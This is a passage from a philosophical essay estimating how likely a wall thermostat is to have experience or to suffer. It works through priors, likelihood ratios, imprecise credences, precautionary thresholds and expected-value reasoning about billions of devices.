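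This record is a good reason to be careful about fish, insects and unresponsive patients, but a weaker one to be careful about thermostats, because every confirmed mistake of this kind involved a creature with a brain. People also make the opposite mistake. Muehlhauser cites the biologist H. S. Jennings, who thought we would assume amoebas were conscious, as we do with dogs, if they were big enough for us to meet every day. If open-minded researchers find indicators nearly everywhere, some of those indicators may be easy to satisfy. The wall thermostat met a few in the Digital Consciousness Model.

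Finally, nobody gets feedback on these judgements, because no one has settled whether any simple machine is conscious. Forecasters learn to be well calibrated, so that about 70% of what they call 70% likely happens, by finding out how their forecasts turned out. Muehlhauser says he has little reason to think he is calibrated about consciousness, and that as far as he knows nobody else is either. Very small probabilities are especially hard to check. If someone rejects *n* independent claims and none turns out to be true, statisticians can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in *n* such claims are true. Someone would therefore need about 3,000 settled cases to support a figure of 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to support 1 in a million.

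### Reasons to go very low

Some small probabilities can be worked out without past results. In a lottery where players pick six numbers from 59, a ticket has about a 1 in 45 million chance of winning the jackpot. That figure comes from counting the possible combinations, since nothing makes any of them more likely than the others.

Nothing a thermostat does is easier to explain by supposing that it feels something, so there is no more reason to think it has experience than to think many other objects do. A toilet cistern also has feedback, a mousetrap has a threshold, and a light switch stores one bit. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that exactly one kind of simple device has experience, because of some special feature. If there are 1,000 kinds and no reason to favor any of them, the probability for each kind is 0.01 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

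The calculation doesn't apply to theories that attribute experience to many devices at once. If every feedback loop has experience, the thermostat and the cistern both have it, so the probability isn't divided between them. Most of the probability that a thermostat has experience must therefore come from broad theories such as unrestricted panpsychism. This makes the estimate easier to think about, because it depends mainly on how plausible those few theories are.

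Total ignorance about whether something is conscious shouldn't lead to a credence of 50%. Muehlhauser says his uncertainty pulls his probabilities of consciousness for a wide range of animals towards roughly 50%. If the same pull applied to every object, we would have to give even odds of consciousness to the thermostat, the thermostat plus the sofa, and the left half of the sofa. Doing so would express a very strong opinion about how common experience is.

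Hoel's more ambitious argument is aimed at large language models but starts with a lookup table, which lists the output for every possible input. A theory that counted such a table as conscious could rely only on which outputs go with which inputs. But experimenters also infer consciousness from a system's outputs, so the theory's predictions could never conflict with their findings. Hoel calls such theories trivial and assumes they are false.

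A wall thermostat is close to a lookup table. Six rows describe everything it does, one for each combination of three temperature zones and two possible previous switch states. The main differences are that the thermostat itself stores the previous state and is made of particular materials. Hoel thinks a testable theory should tie consciousness to continual learning, and a thermostat doesn't learn.

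The weak step in Hoel's argument is the assumption that trivial theories are false. Hoel says that anyone who rejects it can still conclude that no scientifically informative theory would count such a system as conscious. Even if so, a thermostat could have an experience that no informative theory ever detects. The argument therefore gives people who expect consciousness to be open to scientific study a reason to assign a low probability, but it gives no one a reason to assign zero.

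The two-step formula gives an even lower probability for suffering. If the chance of experience is 1 in 10,000 and the chance that some of that experience is bad is 1 in 100, the chance of suffering is 1 in a million, without extreme confidence at either step.

This kind of multiplication can easily make the probability too low. One could require that the thermostat have experience, that the experience have valence, that the valence be negative, and that the feeling be strong enough and last long enough to matter. Giving each of these five conditions a 1 in 10 chance yields 1 in 100,000. But if a thermostat did have experiences with valence, some would quite likely be negative and some would quite likely last, since a room can stay cold all night. The probabilities for those two conditions should therefore be much closer to 1.

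### Whether absurdity is evidence

We can't skip this arithmetic just because many people find the idea of a thermostat feeling something absurd. That reaction would be evidence if people were more likely to have it when thermostats feel nothing than when they feel something. But a thermostat's experience, if it had any, would not change how the device looks or behaves, so people would find the idea equally absurd in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which means the reaction is not evidence either way.

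We learned our sense of what has a mind from dealing with people and animals, and it responds to things like learning, flexible movement and signs of distress, so it isn't arbitrary. But a person's estimate of the probability that a thermostat feels anything should already take account of its lack of these things. Lowering the estimate further because the idea feels absurd would count the same facts twice.

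Our sense of what has a mind also goes wrong on unfamiliar cases. Muehlhauser describes a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. The crab looked nonchalant, so he first thought it must not be conscious, but then it occurred to him that a crab in agony might look like that. Intuitions about minds also vary between cultures. *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* reports that some Japanese people believe objects such as dolls and scissors develop minds after long use, and that they often hold a memorial ceremony before throwing them away. According to the same paper, this is hard to make sense of in traditional Christian culture because the mind is regarded there as a special gift from God. The idea that a thermostat could feel something may likewise seem absurd partly because of how people were brought up.

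Intuition may still legitimately help us choose between theories. Hoel allows that a theory could count as refuted if it says that an extremely simple system is more conscious than a human being. He adds that this requires accepting simple behaviour as evidence against so much consciousness, and he thinks researchers should state such assumptions openly. The rule is sensible, but it works better against Aaronson's grids, which would be *more* conscious than people, than against a thermostat with the faintest possible experience. This is because simple behaviour is good evidence against a rich inner life but much weaker evidence against a trace of one.

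### One number or a range

If the evidence is this thin, perhaps nobody should give a single probability. Some philosophers think that a person with little evidence should instead have an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities. For example, someone might say that the chance of a thermostat having experience is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100.

Vasco Grilo, who writes about animal welfare on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that, as far as he can tell, the available evidence is compatible with a probability of consciousness for leading language models of one in a million, but also of 99.999%. The probability for thermostats is at least as hard to estimate, since no one can say what evidence would settle whether a language model or a thermostat is conscious.

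The arithmetic of updating partly supports him. ELIZA's likelihood ratio is about 0.03, and a thermostat's is probably close to that. With this ratio, a prior of 1 in 1,000 becomes a posterior of 0.00003, and a prior of 1 in 6 becomes 0.006. The odds in the two cases differ by a factor of about 200 both before and after the update.

The evidence lowers the odds at both ends of the range by the same factor, so if two people started far apart, the ratio between their odds stays the same. A range that started at 0 to 1 wouldn't change at all.

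Grilo's claim is weaker than it sounds, because any evidence short of proof is "compatible" with almost any probability if one chooses the right prior. To end at 99.999% with a likelihood ratio of 0.03, someone would have to start with odds of more than 3 million to 1 in favour of the thermostat having experience. Priors are hard to justify, but some are much harder to justify than others, and nobody has offered a reason for this one.

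Grilo also thinks that "How likely is it to be sentient?" may be the wrong question. He compares it to asking how likely an object is to be hot. The answer depends on what one means by "hot", and people who agree about the temperature can still disagree about the word. For him, a system is sentient if the intensity of its experience is anything other than exactly zero, and he takes for granted that all animals and digital systems are sentient in this sense. He would prefer to estimate how intense their experiences are. (His assumption covers a digital thermostat but says nothing about a bimetallic one, which is an odd place for a line to fall.)

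Some disagreements about the probability that a thermostat feels anything may really be about how faint an experience can be and still count. Recognizing this doesn't remove the uncertainty about whether a thermostat feels anything at all, because the intensity of its experience could be exactly zero, as most people believe.

The ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number, and a wide range often doesn't settle what to do, because a precaution may be worthwhile at one end but not at the other. Muehlhauser defends giving single figures. He argues that our decisions already imply rough probabilities, since we treat rocks differently from fish, and that an explicit number is easier for other people to criticize. He still calls his own figures "made-up". Rethink Priorities similarly published its researchers' views on invertebrate sentience as personal opinions and took no official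 position on the probabilities.

For a thermostat, a range of probabilities is more honest than a single number, as long as it comes with reasons for each end. The probability is about 0.00003 if you start from 1 in 1,000, and about 0.006 if you start from 1 in 6. If a report gave only the two results, readers couldn't see that the disagreement is about the starting probability.

### What a tiny probability would justify

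Birch's test for taking precautions doesn't use a number. To count as a sentience candidate, a system must have a realistic, evidence-based possibility of being sentient, and there must be enough evidence to design precautions. The chance that some unknown theory includes thermostats wouldn't meet this standard, because it is a bare possibility unsupported by evidence about the device.

Birch has a second category, the investigation priority, for systems that fall short of being sentience candidates. To qualify, a system must be affected by human activity in ways that might call for precautions, and further research must plausibly be able to make it a sentience candidate. Thermostats might meet the first condition, since people make and control all of them. They fail the second, because there is nothing left to discover about how a bimetallic thermostat works. Any discovery that changed its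 status would have to come from studying people and animals.

In 2023, Sebo and Robert Long argued that a being deserves at least some moral consideration if it has a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they treated 1 in 1,000 as enough. We often act on risks of that size. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that a child was hiding in a shed, a demolition crew would be wrong to knock the shed down without looking inside.

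By this standard, the thermostat's status depends on the prior. With ELIZA's likelihood ratio, a prior of 1 in 6 leaves the thermostat at about 6 in 1,000, above the threshold, while a prior of 1 in 1,000 leaves it far below. The shed example also relies on facts that the threshold leaves out. Looking inside takes little time, the possible harm is enormous, and the crew knows what to do if they find a child. If looking took a year and the worst outcome was a mild headache, a 1 in 1,000 chance wouldn't justify it.

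An expected-value calculation takes the size of the harm into account. One multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that there are a billion thermostats and that each spends four hours a day in a room that is too cold, for a total of 4 billion hours. Suppose also that if thermostats suffer at all, they suffer during those hours. The table measures the result in hours of mild discomfort for a chilly person:

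| P(suffers) | How bad each hour is, compared with a chilly person's | Expected total per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The same | 4 million hours |
| 1 in a million | The same | 4,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | One ten-thousandth as bad | 24 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | One millionth as bad | About a seventh of a second |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100 billion, and nothing we know about thermostats rules out either. With enough devices, even a tiny probability could be important, but we can't tell from this calculation whether it is.

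The expected number of sufferers can also be misleading. If each of a billion identical devices has a 1 in a million chance of suffering, the expected number is 1,000, but because the devices are identical, presumably either all of them suffer or none do.

### When remote possibilities take over

Many people distrust such sums because they let the least likely possibilities decide everything. By the same arithmetic, bacteria would matter far more than a billion thermostats, since Earth has roughly 10³⁰ of them, 10²¹ times as many, and a bacterium is at least as good a candidate for feeling as a thermostat. Particles are far more numerous still, so someone who followed the arithmetic consistently would soon neglect both thermostats and people and devote everything to the possible feelings of electrons.

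The obvious solution is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the next day. He thought that since such men don't worry about this, people could reasonably treat any smaller chance as zero.

Defenders of expected value reply that cutoffs also lead to bad results. Suppose a million drivers each take a shortcut that has a 1 in a million chance of killing someone. If each driver may ignore a risk that small, nobody has a reason to avoid the shortcut, yet there is about a 63% chance that at least one person will die. Small risks add up, so ignoring each one separately will sometimes mean ignoring a large combined risk.

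This reply is good in general but works less well for thermostats. The drivers' risks are independent, so more drivers make a death more likely, whereas the thermostats' risks all depend on the same unknown fact about consciousness. Adding another billion thermostats would double the amount of suffering if they suffer, but the chance that any of them suffers would stay at 1 in a million. One can therefore reject a cutoff for drivers and still hesitate to give much weight to a single remote possibility about thermostats.

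The source of a small probability also matters. Engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from records of past journeys, but the figure for thermostats comes from guesses about theories and could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. Muehlhauser says he is unsure whether to act on probabilities like his. His organization nevertheless began looking into grants for fish welfare after his investigation, partly because people kill so many fish and some ways of helping them seemed cheap. He had also put the probability for trout at 60%, so that decision didn't rest on a remote possibility.

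### Not knowing which way to turn the dial

Another advantage of fish welfare is that people have some idea of what harms a fish, whereas nobody knows what harms a thermostat. Suppose thermostats do suffer, and a warmer room has a chance *h* of making things better for them and a chance *k* of making things worse by the same amount. The expected benefit of warming the rooms is then proportional to *h* − *k*. If *h* and *k* are equal, the expected benefit is zero, however many thermostats there are and however likely they are to suffer.

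Even a slight reason to favour one direction would change this. If *h* were 0.51 and *k* were 0.49, warming every room enough to end the supposed suffering would be worth 0.02 × 4,000 = 80 hours a day in the second row of the table. The fact that the device "tries" to warm the room is not such a reason, because it depends only on whether someone has wired the box to a heater or a cooler. The sign of the error signal is not one either, because it can be reversed.

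Birch suggests judging precautions partly by whether they are adequate to the risk, and no thermostat setting could meet that standard. Making fewer thermostats is a precaution that doesn't depend on the setting, but it would prevent any satisfaction they have as well as any suffering, and no one knows which is greater. We can be confident, however, that people without heating controls would feel uncomfortably hot or cold.
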